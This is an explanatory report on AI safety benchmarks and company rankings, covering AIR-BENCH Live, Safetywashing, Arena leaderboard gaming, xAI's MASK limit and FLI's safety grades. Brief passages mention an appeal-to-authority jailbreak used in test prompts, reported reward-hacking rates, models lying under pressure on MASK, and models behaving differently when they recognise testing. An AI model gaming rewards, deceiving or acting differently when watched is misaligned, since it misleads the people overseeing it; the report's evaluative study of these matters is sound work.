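*AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade et al., 2026) addressed the first row of the table above by rewriting AIR-Bench's prompts. The team first updated the benchmark's list of risks. Software searched 16 government and policy sources for new rules, and an AI model compared each rule with the existing list. This added 21 risks, including theft of a model's weights and autonomous cyberattacks, to the original 314.

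For each risk, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini then wrote eight candidate prompts, each in the style of a randomly chosen persona. The larger GPT-5.4 criticised them, and the smaller model revised them once or twice. Five prompts per risk were kept. The software also made a second version of each that opens with an appeal to authority, which is a simple jailbreak technique. Another AI model translated everything into Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese. Humans can review the prompts at several points, but the process can run without human review.

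The team tested each of the 14 models on 2,680 of the new prompts, 670 of them in English, and on the 2024 prompts. GPT-5.4-mini scored the replies to both sets, giving 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive reply and 0 for full compliance.

| Model | 2024 prompts | New prompts, English | Change | New prompts, four languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
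| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.91 | +0.01 | 0.89 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.74 | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.73 | 0.67 | −0.06 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.67 | 0.65 | −0.02 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.64 | +0.03 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.68 | 0.63 | −0.05 | 0.60 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.81 | 0.62 | −0.19 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.70 | 0.61 | −0.09 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.56 | −0.02 | 0.57 |
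| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.69 | 0.49 | −0.20 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.59 | 0.45 | −0.14 | 0.48 |
| Mistral Large | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.17 |

Filters in OpenAI's and Anthropic's services blocked every prompt before it reached GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8, so the two perfect scores don't measure how the models behave. A fifth possible explanation for any rise in a safety score is therefore that the developer put a better filter in front of the model. Filters protect users of the service, but Naphade and colleagues didn't measure how many harmless requests these filters block.

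Grok 4.3 is the only model in the study that made one of the three big gains. It scored 0.74 on the old prompts, close to the 0.77 that FLI reported, despite a different judge and scoring rule. It scored 0.72 on the new prompts, and with 670 prompts a difference of 0.02 could easily be chance. The study didn't test Grok 4, so the size of the gain on new prompts is unknown. But models scored 0.06 lower on the new prompts on average, so Grok 4 would probably have scored no higher on them than the 0.40 it scored on the old ones. Most of xAI's gain therefore seems to carry over to new wording.

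Grok's results by type of risk also suggest that it does not refuse everything. It scored 0.90 for violent acts and 0.92 for defamation, but 0.14 for automated decision-making and 0.03 for erotic content.

DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, dropped the most. Among the 12 models that the filters didn't cover, Kimi K2 fell from second place to seventh. The rank correlation between the old and new orders of those 12 is about 0.69, so rewriting the prompts changed the middle of the ranking quite a lot. Kimi K2 scored far better than Llama 3.3 70B on the old prompts, but someone choosing between them on the new prompts might have picked Llama.

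The study's own figures only weakly support its claim that the largest drops occur in the models that comply most with harmful requests. On the old prompts, Kimi K2 had refused more than any unfiltered model except Claude Haiku 4.5, while GPT-4o complied more often and hardly dropped. A clearer pattern is that models with downloadable weights dropped by an average of 0.11, compared with 0.02 for the five unfiltered closed models. Partial filtering of the closed models might explain some of this difference, since open models don't run inside a developer's service.

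A large drop doesn't prove that a developer trained on the old prompts. DeepSeek R1's score fell by 0.14, but it had scored so poorly on the old prompts that DeepSeek is unlikely to have prepared it for them. Half of the new prompts also contain the appeal to authority, so a model's score could drop because credentials easily influence its answers. Separate scores for the prompts with and without the appeal would show how much of each drop comes from it.

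AIR-BENCH Live has no scores for Z.ai's GLM models or for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so Z.ai's rise from 0.55 to 0.94, the largest of all, has not been tested on new wording. The drops for DeepSeek's two earlier models are a reason for caution about V4 Pro's 0.78, but V4 Pro may have had better safety training.

The study has other limits. GPT-5.4-mini both wrote the prompts and judged the replies, so its blind spots affect both steps. The new prompts mostly cover the old risks, and the study doesn't report separate results for the 21 added risks, which would have better tested whether safety training extends to risks that weren't on the list. Naphade and colleagues have also published the new prompts, so developers can train on them too, but because the process is automated, an evaluator can easily write another set.

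Models that refuse more harmful requests may not behave better when they work on their own. Gray Swan's tracker measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without really doing its task. iAfrica reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases and xAI's later Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and that open models from Z.ai were among the worst. These are newer models and a different kind of test, so the results don't contradict the AIR-Bench gains, but they suggest that learning to refuse harmful requests doesn't teach a model to be honest about its own work.

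### Does capability raise safety scores by itself?

In 2024 it was reasonable to suspect that many safety scores were rising simply because models were getting smarter. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested this on dozens of models. They took 12 ordinary capability benchmarks, covering things like mathematics, medical questions and common sense, and put the results in a table B with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They then used principal component analysis, a method that finds the single combination of columns along which the models differ most. Each model's capability score is its position along that combination:

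capability scoreᵢ = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

PC₁ is the list of weights the method gives to the benchmarks, and i is the model. The single capability score captured about 71% of the variation among 26 chat models. The last step was to calculate the rank correlation between the capability scores and the results of each safety test, scored so that higher means safer.

| Safety test | Correlation with capability |
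|---|---|
| ETHICS (recognising what is morally acceptable) | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 0.81 |
| BBQ, questions with enough information to answer | 0.77 |
| Chatbot Arena (users' preferences) | 0.62 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | −0.37 |
| Three sets of jailbreaks on HarmBench | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| MACHIAVELLI (harmful conduct in text games) | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy (repeating the user's opinion) | −0.67 |
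| Knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other. A developer could therefore raise its ETHICS or TruthfulQA score just by building a bigger model, and then advertise the gain as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues concluded that this was possible with about half of the safety benchmarks they examined. They noted that Google DeepMind had presented the answerable BBQ questions as a measure of safety, although BBQ includes them only as a check on the ambiguous ones.

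Greater capability probably doesn't explain xAI's gain, because more capable models tended to resist jailbreaks slightly less well in the HarmBench figures. The comparison isn't exact, since HELM sends HarmBench's requests without the jailbreaks. The study also didn't cover AIR-Bench 2024.

Later results mostly support the finding that refusing harmful requests doesn't come automatically with capability. In AIR-BENCH Live, the small Llama 3 8B scored higher than the much larger Llama 3.3 70B on the old prompts and nearly matched it on the new English ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model, scored higher than every other unfiltered model. But the correlation with capability depends on how developers train their models, so Ren and colleagues, who measured models from 2024 and earlier, recommend checking it again as training methods change. They also note that a low correlation doesn't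 make a test good, since a test that measured nothing would have one too.

### The clearest case of working a leaderboard

The best-documented case of developers exploiting a public leaderboard involves Chatbot Arena (now Arena), which FLI uses to choose the companies it grades. Users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer, so Arena measures general preference rather than safety. Some researchers, however, used to treat it as a test of how well models follow human wishes.

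*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that Arena let a few favoured companies privately test several versions of a model and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period studied. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the usual rating scale, a model with a 100-point lead would win about 64% of votes against the lower-rated model.

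This can work even if the versions are identical. Suppose a company enters ten copies of one model, and chance moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of 20 points. The highest of the ten scores will on average be about 31 points too high. Singh and colleagues confirmed on the real site that entering several versions gives an advantage, even when the versions are identical or differ only slightly.

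Companies can also shape the model itself to suit Arena. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that some models may have overfitted to the formats and subjects popular there, and so may do better on Arena than on questions from other people.

A developer could do the same with a safety leaderboard. AIR-Bench's prompts are public, so a company could privately score ten candidate versions and release the best one without training on any of the prompts. Part of that version's score would be luck and would not carry over to fresh prompts. No comparable documentation exists of a developer doing this for safety.

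Arena's users constantly write new questions, so companies couldn't memorise them, but they could still raise their published scores by choosing which result to publish. An evaluator with a hidden test set therefore also needs to limit private attempts or publish the results of all of them.

### xAI's limit on MASK

A company can also adopt a leaderboard test as its own target, as xAI did with MASK, the CAIS dashboard's test of honesty under pressure. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025) required a model's dishonesty rate on MASK to be below one half before release. The company's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (December 2025) kept the same limit.

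Most leading models meet this standard easily. In dashboard results FLI collected in May 2026, GPT-5.5 lied 9.9% of the time, and five of the eight models were below 40%. Grok 4.3 scored 48.3%, just under xAI's 50% limit, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large would have exceeded it. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error on Grok's figure would be about three points, so its true rate could be above the limit.

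Such a narrow pass is better seen as an example of how a lenient limit on a public test gives a company little reason to improve once it has passed. It doesn't show that xAI trained Grok on MASK, because a company that had done so could probably have got a much lower rate.

In AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, Stein-Perlman argued that the choice of test was the more serious problem, because MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. This is plausible, since a model could answer honestly under pressure in a short conversation and still take dangerous actions when it works on its own for hours. xAI acknowledged a related weakness in its framework, writing that a system may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

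xAI also treated the limit as flexible. The LessWrong version of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes xAI's documentation for Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model. xAI wrote there that the model's MASK results weren't a serious concern, because few people would use it as a general assistant. The framework had no exception for programming models, and xAI would hardly have needed this defence if the model had passed comfortably.

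The second numerical limit in the 2025 frameworks required models to answer fewer than 5% of restricted questions on biology and chemistry. xAI measured this with an internal test it built with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Grok 4.3 answered 44% of the dangerous virology questions in the CAIS dashboard, which is far above 5%, though only Claude Opus 4.7 answered fewer. The two tests contain different questions, and the dashboard may have tested Grok without all of xAI's filters. But if Grok did pass the internal test, much of its refusal behaviour didn't carry over to questions that outside experts consider too dangerous to answer.

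xAI dropped both limits from the framework it put into effect on 30 June 2026. The new framework doesn't mention MASK, and it says only that xAI uses "a set of benchmarks" for loss of control and releases models whose risks it judges acceptable. xAI may have dropped MASK because it agreed that the test was a poor measure of the danger. But the change also removed a precise promise that Grok 4.3 had only just kept. Breaking that promise could have exposed xAI to a fine under SB 53.

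## How developers have responded to low grades

Of the eight companies that FLI graded in both December 2025 and July 2026, only Meta raised its score. Meta had also done several things that FLI had told it to do, as the argument about reputational pressure would predict. But a California law that took effect in January 2026 required some of the same things. Since FLI began grading them, Meta and three other leading companies have also weakened their pledges to pause development.

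### The grades from 2024 to 2026

FLI graded six companies in the first edition of its ranking, in 2024. Anthropic came first with a C and the other five got a D+ or lower, including Meta, which failed, according to an IEEE Spectrum article that a forum user reposted as *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, said at the time that the purpose was "not to shame anybody". By July 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind held the top three places, and have kept them since.

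The table compares the scores that the Future of Life Institute published in December 2025 with those in its July 2026 report.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change in score | Rank | Answered FLI's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | −0.01 | 1 → 1 | Both times |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | −0.03 | 2 → 2 | Both times |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | −0.07 | 3 → 3 | Both times |
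| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | −0.52 | 4 → 7 | 2025 only |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) | −0.24 | 5 → 5 | Both times |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | +0.22 | 6 → 4 | 2026 only |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | −0.55 | 7 → 8 | Neither time |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) | −0.11 | 8 → 6 | Neither time |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 (F) | | 9 | No |

The average score of the eight companies graded in both editions fell from 1.56 to 1.39, which the ranks don't show. Alibaba Cloud's score fell, but it moved up two places because the scores of xAI and DeepSeek fell further. Meta improved its score, but it would have risen from sixth to fourth even with its earlier score of 1.10, because xAI and Z.ai both dropped below that.

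Some of these changes probably come from the grading rather than the companies. Two of the eight reviewers left between the editions and one new reviewer joined. FLI also added its indicators on incidents and military use to the current-harms domain, so grades in that domain aren't strictly comparable. Meta's grade there fell from D+ to D-, and one reviewer mentioned a $375 million jury verdict over children's safety. The domain's older indicators covered test scores, fine-tuning, watermarking and privacy, so such a verdict wouldn't obviously have counted under them.

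The reviewers also seem to have marked some companies more strictly. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud fell from a D to an F for risk assessment, although they had very little to withdraw, since FLI had told them in December to start publishing basic model evaluations. In December the reviewers had praised Chinese companies for practices their government requires. In July they gave less credit for these, and FLI wrote that the companies' ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than any leadership on safety.

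If the marking did get stricter, the small drops at the top may not reflect worse safety practices, and Meta improved more than its score shows. The other seven companies lost 0.22 points on average, about as much as Meta gained.

### Public replies and survey answers

The easiest response to a bad grade is a statement to the press. In December 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind gave reporters general statements about their safety work, and xAI sent what appeared to be an automatic reply, "Legacy media lies". It is unclear from such replies whether anyone at the companies took the grades seriously.

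Mistral seems to have a more basic disagreement with FLI, about how serious the risks of frontier AI are. FLI's reviewers say Mistral's leaders consistently play down these risks and sometimes dismiss them. If the leaders think the risks are small, they have little reason to work on a grade that depends heavily on preparing for them. But FLI first graded Mistral in July 2026, so it is too early to tell whether the company will try to improve its grade by the next edition.

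Answering FLI's survey is a better sign of interest, because it takes work and can lead to embarrassing admissions. Five companies answered in each of the last two editions, though not the same five. Meta answered in the next edition after FLI told it to in December. xAI stopped answering, which FLI described as the company's first failure to submit since the first edition. FLI gives no reason, but SpaceX had bought xAI in February 2026, so the staff who dealt with FLI may have left or had other priorities, or the company may have decided that answering wasn't worth the effort.

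Cumming described the December 2025 survey as the first in which five leading companies took part. This most likely means that the total reached five for the first time, rather than that all five were new participants, since FLI listed answering the survey as new progress only for Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

In both editions, the five companies that answered took the top five places. This may be partly because answers give reviewers something to credit. FLI learned most of what it knows about Google DeepMind's and Meta's whistleblowing rules from their answers. But companies that do more safety work also have more to report, so they may be more willing to answer.

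The two companies that changed whether they participated give a little more evidence. Meta started answering and gained 0.22 points, while xAI stopped and lost 0.52. However, DeepSeek lost even more without changing its participation, so xAI's score could easily have fallen even if it had kept answering.

### Did companies follow FLI's advice?

FLI gives each company a list of recommended improvements, so readers can use the next edition to check whether the company acted on them. This table covers some of the main recommendations.

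| Company | Advice in December 2025 | Situation in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Set measurable danger thresholds, use more independent outside testers | Thresholds still mostly qualitative, no independent audit |
| OpenAI | Set measurable thresholds, lobby less against state AI laws | FLI made similar requests again |
| Google DeepMind | Set measurable thresholds, clarify who makes decisions, lobby less | FLI made similar requests again |
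| xAI | Test for more risks, define what happens when a model crosses a limit | Tests had "gaping holes", still no such procedure |
| Z.ai | Publish a safety framework and a whistleblowing policy, improve test scores | Published neither, but test scores rose |
| Meta | Improve risk assessments, strengthen whistleblower protections, answer the survey | Much fuller assessments, new whistleblowing procedure in development, survey answered |
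| DeepSeek | Publish a framework and a whistleblowing policy, answer the survey | Did none of these |
| Alibaba Cloud | Publish a framework and a whistleblowing policy, answer the survey | Did none of these |

Only Meta acted on most of the advice it received. The top three companies received much the same advice twice, and the advice they ignored was mostly expensive or restrictive. For instance, a measurable threshold could force a company to delay a model it wants to release, while a vague one leaves room for argument. Reviewers thought OpenAI's record on legislation had got worse, and criticised the company for opposing California's SB 53, for backtracking on an Illinois bill within a month, and for its connection to Leading the Future, a political fundraising group.

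Z.ai answers the survey, and in December it told FLI that it was developing a plan for existential risks. Seven months later it still hadn't published a framework, and its grade for existential safety was still an F. Its test scores rose, but several things unrelated to FLI could explain that.

Press attention doesn't seem to have raised the lowest grades. The Fortune article *It’s ‘kind of jarring’* (Kulp, 2025) drew attention to the very poor marks for existential safety at companies such as Meta, DeepSeek and xAI. All three got another F in that domain in July.

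None of the three Chinese companies has published a whistleblowing policy either, though this is one of the easiest items to complete. If a ranking alone could get companies to take easy steps, it should have worked here. One possible reason it didn't, suggested by FLI's grading sheet, is that China has no legal framework for protecting whistleblowers, especially on AI safety. The Chinese companies therefore had low grades but no legal duty, while American companies had both.

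### Meta's improvement

Meta's case is the best evidence that an FLI grade can change a company's practice. Meta failed in 2024 and got a D in December 2025. In April 2026 it replaced its old framework with a more detailed one, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, and in July 2026 it got a D+.

The new framework sets out how Meta will assess the risk of losing control of a model. First, Meta checks whether the model has the minimum skills needed to contribute to a disaster. If it does, Meta gives it more complex and realistic tasks. The framework also has numerical benchmarks for some cyber risks, although Meta hasn't disclosed specific thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

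Meta also published a long safety report on its Muse Spark model. Meta found that without safeguards the model reached its "high risk" level for chemical and biological dangers, and that with safeguards the remaining risk was moderate or lower. Several outside organisations tested the model, including Apollo Research, which looks for signs that models deceive their developers, and Irregular, which tests cyber capabilities. These tests finished before Meta's staff began using the model widely. Meta did better on this point than OpenAI, which ranked two places higher but whose outside tests of GPT-5.5 finished only after a period of broad internal use.

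These are changes in Meta's practices, or at least in what it reports about them. FLI's reviewers still criticised the framework for giving the board no power over releases. FLI also credits Meta with a bug bounty (a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws) that covers catastrophic risks, but FLI's own grading sheet describes the programme as limited to privacy and security problems. At least one of the improvements listed for Meta may therefore be an error.

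Some of Meta's higher score came directly from answering FLI's survey. Its largest gain was in information sharing, from D- to D+, and FLI counts survey participation in that domain. If the reviewers weighted the indicators equally, answering could have added as much as 0.07 points to Meta's overall score, about a third of its gain.

Two other reasons are plausible for the rest. Meta reorganised its leadership, and FLI's reviewers noticed a change in its attitude to advanced AI afterwards. SB 53 also came into force, requiring large developers to publish a framework and, when they release a new frontier model, to report their assessments of catastrophic risk and the involvement of outside evaluators. Meta's safety report covers the same subjects, so the company could have done all of this to comply with the law, without any influence from FLI.

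### Whistleblowing policies

Whistleblowing policies are useful for comparing the two explanations because the law's requirements differ slightly from the index's criteria. The parts of SB 53 that FLI cites protect employees who report serious dangers to the authorities. They also require an internal channel for anonymous reports, with monthly updates to the person who made the report. FLI gives credit for these protections, but also for publishing the full policy.

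The closest match between FLI's activity and a developer's later decision is Anthropic's publication of its whistleblowing policy. In December 2025, FLI recorded that Anthropic had shared more details of the policy and promised to release a public version soon. By July 2026, Anthropic had a public version, last updated in February. The provisions that FLI cites didn't require publication, so complying with them doesn't fully explain why Anthropic published the policy.

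This doesn't prove that FLI caused the decision. Anthropic may have already planned to publish the policy and then mentioned the plan to FLI because the survey has 16 questions on whistleblowing. Employees or other campaigners may also have asked for it. The index seems to have given Anthropic an occasion to make the promise and outsiders an easy way to check whether the company had kept it.

OpenAI, the only other company with a public policy, updated it in January 2026, the month SB 53 took effect. Meta's wording suggests the law's influence even more clearly. Meta told FLI that it was developing a way for staff to report any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" arising from catastrophic risk, a phrase SB 53 also uses. It said staff would be able to report anonymously through internal channels, which the law also requires.

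These policies are easier to criticise now that they are public, but they are still not good. FLI's reviewers liked the range of reporting channels and the coverage of AI-specific concerns. But even the leading companies scored at or near zero on standards for investigating complaints and on checking whether the whole system works.

### Did the law or the ranking cause the changes?

One way to separate the effect of laws and codes from the effect of FLI's grades is to compare items that a law or code also covers with items that mainly earn credit from FLI. If companies respond mostly to the law, the legally covered items should improve more. The table uses the legal provisions that FLI lists beside its indicators.

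| Item | Law or code | Change by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | SB 53 requires it, as do newer laws in New York and Illinois | New versions from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. None from Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral |
| Reports on tests for dangerous capabilities | SB 53, EU code of practice | Meta's became much fuller, xAI's stayed thin |
| Internal whistleblowing channel | SB 53 | Meta was developing one for AI risks |
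| Public whistleblowing policy | Not required by the provisions FLI cites | Anthropic published one, seven of the nine companies still had none |
| Answers to FLI's survey | None | Meta joined, xAI left |
| Human uplift trials | The EU code lists them only as one possible method | No company ran one on the model FLI graded |
| Independent review of a company's own safety tests | Illinois will require a related yearly audit from 2028 | FLI found none at any of the nine companies |

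Developers changed more on the items that a law covers. Frameworks are the clearest example, because some of the new text closely follows the statute. Anthropic's *Frontier Compliance Framework*, last updated in March 2026, is separate from its older Responsible Scaling Policy. It covers foreseeable and material risks of large-scale harm, including more than 50 deaths in one incident or $1 billion in damage. SB 53 uses almost the same definition. Anthropic says the older policy uses "catastrophic risk" differently, for the most extreme dangers. FLI had been asking for measurable thresholds, but these numbers came from the law.

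A law doesn't guarantee a good result either. xAI published a new framework in December 2025, but FLI's grading sheet still listed the August version, and FLI's reviewers found no defined authority to decide what happens when a model crosses a threshold. The EU code is voluntary, so it can influence only companies that sign it or expect regulators to use it as a standard.

Human uplift trials, which compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without help from an AI, are the clearest example of something FLI gives credit for but no law requires. In December 2025, FLI criticised Anthropic for leaving such a trial out of its latest round of testing. Anthropic then ran two for Claude Opus 4.6, including one in which experts with PhDs had to work out the steps for reconstructing a difficult virus. But it ran none for Opus 4.7, the model that FLI graded in July. OpenAI hasn't reported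 a randomised trial since GPT-5. Panoplia Laboratories included Gemini 2.5 Pro in a laboratory trial that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped to fund, but Google DeepMind's documentation for Gemini 3.1 Pro mentions no new trial.

Companies still run these trials occasionally, but FLI checks only the flagship model at the time of each edition. If FLI had graded Opus 4.6, Anthropic would have had two trials to show. Even so, a company that cared a great deal about this indicator would make sure every new flagship had a trial.

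The comparison between law and ranking has a serious weakness because the two groups also differ in cost. Rewriting a framework takes some staff time, whereas an uplift trial needs participants, expert supervision and often weeks of work for a model that the company may replace a few months later. Companies might skip the trials because of the expense even if a law encouraged them.

A better test would compare steps that take about the same effort. Publishing a whistleblowing policy and formally setting up an anonymous reporting channel are both easy. American companies did more to set up the channel, which the law requires, than to publish a policy, but Anthropic did both. Meta also answered FLI's survey, which no law required. The ranking therefore probably has some influence on easy steps, though less than the law.

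FLI found no company that pays independent experts to check its own safety evaluations. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they follow their frameworks, and to publish a redacted report. This requirement is close to FLI's indicator, though not identical. If companies commission independent checks soon after the law applies, having ignored FLI's indicator for years, this would be strong evidence that they respond to legal duties rather than grades.

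### Weaker pledges to pause

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all made some commitment to stop development or release if a model approached a danger limit. By July 2026, FLI's reviewers had concluded that all four had weakened or voided these commitments. This is the most important evidence against the pressure argument. Axios led its coverage of the July edition with this finding.

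Several of the changes let a company do less if its competitors are doing less. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pausing even if its competitors did not. Its current policy allows it to consider how its models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors when justifying a decision to go ahead. If this comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which selects some of the directors, must explicitly approve it.

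OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025, between FLI's first and second editions. It can adjust its safeguards in response to other developers' releases, as long as it says so publicly, the overall risk of severe harm doesn't rise, and its own safeguards stay more protective than theirs. FLI's reviewers said that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had also gone backwards.

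These changes had surprisingly little effect on the grades:

| Company | Safety frameworks, December 2025 | Safety frameworks, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |

Anthropic's grade went up in the same edition in which one reviewer wrote that its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Its overall score fell by only 0.01, and it kept first place. The main reason is probably that the reviewers found Anthropic's documents the most detailed, with definitions, risk tiers and arrangements for outside review. The reviewers weighed the loss of one very important promise against a lot of other material, and some may have given it more weight than others.

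This is a problem for FLI's theory of change. A company that reads the results could reasonably conclude that it can drop a demanding promise and protect its grade by adding detail elsewhere. FLI does tell Anthropic to reverse the change, and its reviewers criticized it bluntly, but many people will see only the letter grade, not the criticism in the text.

The companies have a reasonable defence. If one developer stops while the others carry on, the overall risk may fall very little, and the developer that stopped may lose its influence. A promise also has limited value if the company would break it under pressure. But a promise to stop only if competitors stop gives every company a reason to wait for the others, which is why FLI's reviewers feared a race to the bottom.

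Given the timing, the grades were probably not a major consideration for the companies. FLI has graded all four since 2024, and each had good reason to expect criticism for weakening its pledges, but they did it anyway. This fits the view that companies may take easy steps in response to a safety grade, but won't accept a large disadvantage against their competitors.

Some of the same companies have also spoken favourably about slowing down. The head of Google DeepMind said at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in January 2026 that he would support a pause, and in June Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development. None of them offered to stop first, and FLI pointed out that all three made their support conditional on other companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time under terms everyone could verify.

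After the July grades, some companies took steps that resemble what FLI's reviewers had wanted. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a second essay on pacing AI development, in which he described voluntary steps the company had taken towards the laws he wants. OpenAI agreed to some form of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company to check what it is doing. But the leading developers had also had serious security incidents over the summer, and these gave them a much more urgent reason to act than FLI's C grade did.

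### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Transparency Index also records how developers respond, and its first two editions are in one way easier to compare than FLI's because both used the same 100 indicators. In October 2023, its researchers scored ten developers using public information the researchers had found themselves, and the average was 37. In May 2024, they scored 14 developers, but this time they asked the developers to submit reports, and the average rose to 58.

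Bommasani and colleagues, who produced the index, found that much of the increase came from these reports. On average, each developer disclosed previously unpublished information about 16.6 indicators. If each of these was worth one point, the average score without them would have been about 41, slightly above the 2023 figure. This comparison is rough because the second edition included four more developers. But because developers wrote the reports for the index, the link between the index and the disclosures is much more direct than anything in FLI's record.

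The result also suggests that asking companies directly works better than grading them and hoping they respond. A developer may already have the information but never have had a reason to publish it. This may also be true of some of the information companies gave in response to FLI's survey.

The Transparency Index scores only disclosure, so a developer that publishes information covered by an indicator has done what the index is meant to encourage. FLI's indicators on frameworks and whistleblowing are less direct measures of what a company does, because it can publish a document and then ignore it.

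However, the gain doesn't seem to have lasted, since the average was back down to 40 in 2025, with new questions and new companies. Developers could have learned to answer the old questions and then done worse on the new ones. But the average would also fall if the new questions were harder or the new companies more secretive, even if the original developers were as open as before. Researchers could test this by comparing the scores of developers that were in both editions on only the questions that stayed the same.

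## Do rankings match how deployed systems behave?

A developer can publish a better framework or get a higher test score without making its products safer for users. To find out whether rankings reflect safety in practice, researchers have to look at *deployed behaviour*, meaning what a released system does with real users and tools. The limited evidence mostly supports Anthropic's high ranking and xAI's low one, but fits Google's less well. It also includes serious incidents at the companies that rank best.

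### What a fair check would need

To test whether FLI's grades predict harm, a researcher needs a measure of harm that FLI's reviewers didn't use, since otherwise the grades and the outcomes would agree automatically. The harm also has to come after the grades, and the researcher has to adjust for how many people use each system and how much of the harm becomes public.

The last adjustment can reverse the result. The number of incidents that the public hears about, R, is roughly

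R = N × h × d × p

where N is the number of users, h is the rate of serious incidents per user, d is the share of incidents that someone detects, and p is the share of detected incidents that become public. Here are two invented companies:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 100 million |
| Serious incidents per million users | 2 | 6 |
| Actual incidents | 200 | 600 |
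| Share that someone detects | 50% | 20% |
| Share of those that become public | 80% | 25% |
| Public incidents | 80 | 30 |

Company B is three times as dangerous as company A but has fewer than half as many public incidents. A company that looks for problems and reports them tends to look worse than one that does neither. Lawsuits partly avoid this bias, because a family can sue without the company's cooperation. But suing is easier in some countries than in others, so counting lawsuits may understate the harm from Chinese systems.

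For agents, the number of tasks or hours would also be a better denominator than the number of users. One person can set an agent to work for hours, which gives it more chances to do damage.

### FLI's list of incidents

In July 2026, FLI added an indicator for major safety incidents. It covers publicly reported cases in which a company's AI products caused or could have caused serious harm, and how the company responded. FLI describes it as a reality check on companies' disclosed safety practices.

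That is a good reason to include it in the index. But the reviewers had the list when they graded current harms, so the incidents aren't independent evidence that those grades are right. xAI failed the domain partly because of a scandal over sexualised images, so citing the scandal to confirm the F would count it twice.

The list also mixes very different events. DeepSeek left a database open to anyone who found it, exposing more than a million records, including users' chats. Hackers stole 450 repositories of code and training data from Mistral. Neither event is evidence about how a model replies. Anthropic's entry includes an espionage group's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about thirty organisations. It also includes press reports that Claude may have been used in targeting a school in Minab, Iran, where a strike killed at least 175 people. Anthropic has neither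 confirmed nor denied these reports.

Ranking companies by these incidents would require a severity scale that covers leaked chats, stolen code and deaths. FLI doesn't provide one, and its list doesn't adjust for the number of users.

### Using the December 2025 grades instead

The previous edition's grades are a better starting point because they predate the incidents of 2026 and the index did not yet have an incident indicator. For current harms, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave Anthropic a C+, Google DeepMind a C and OpenAI a C-. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud got a D+, Z.ai got a D, and xAI got an F a few weeks before its image scandal began.

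This is weak evidence in favour of the grades. If one of eight companies goes on to have the worst scandal, a random ranking would have put that company last one time in eight. If the bottom two companies had also had the two worst records, that would be stronger evidence, because a random ranking would match that result only one time in 28. Even a rank correlation of 0.7 between grades and harm would leave a lot of doubt, because with eight companies the true correlation could be anywhere from about zero to 0.94.

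The other incidents fit the grades less well. FLI's list for 2026 includes deaths allegedly linked to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, yet these companies had two of the three best grades for current harms. But they may simply have more users and larger government customers than, for example, Z.ai.

Some incidents are hard to place before or after the grades. In 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. According to FLI's grading sheet, OpenAI had banned the attacker's account eight months earlier, and twelve employees had reportedly flagged the conversations as a sign of imminent danger and recommended telling the police. OpenAI did not do so, and the attacker opened a second account. The killings happened after the December edition, but OpenAI's decision not to contact the police came before it. OpenAI later apologised and loosened its criteria for contacting the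 police.

### Grok's images

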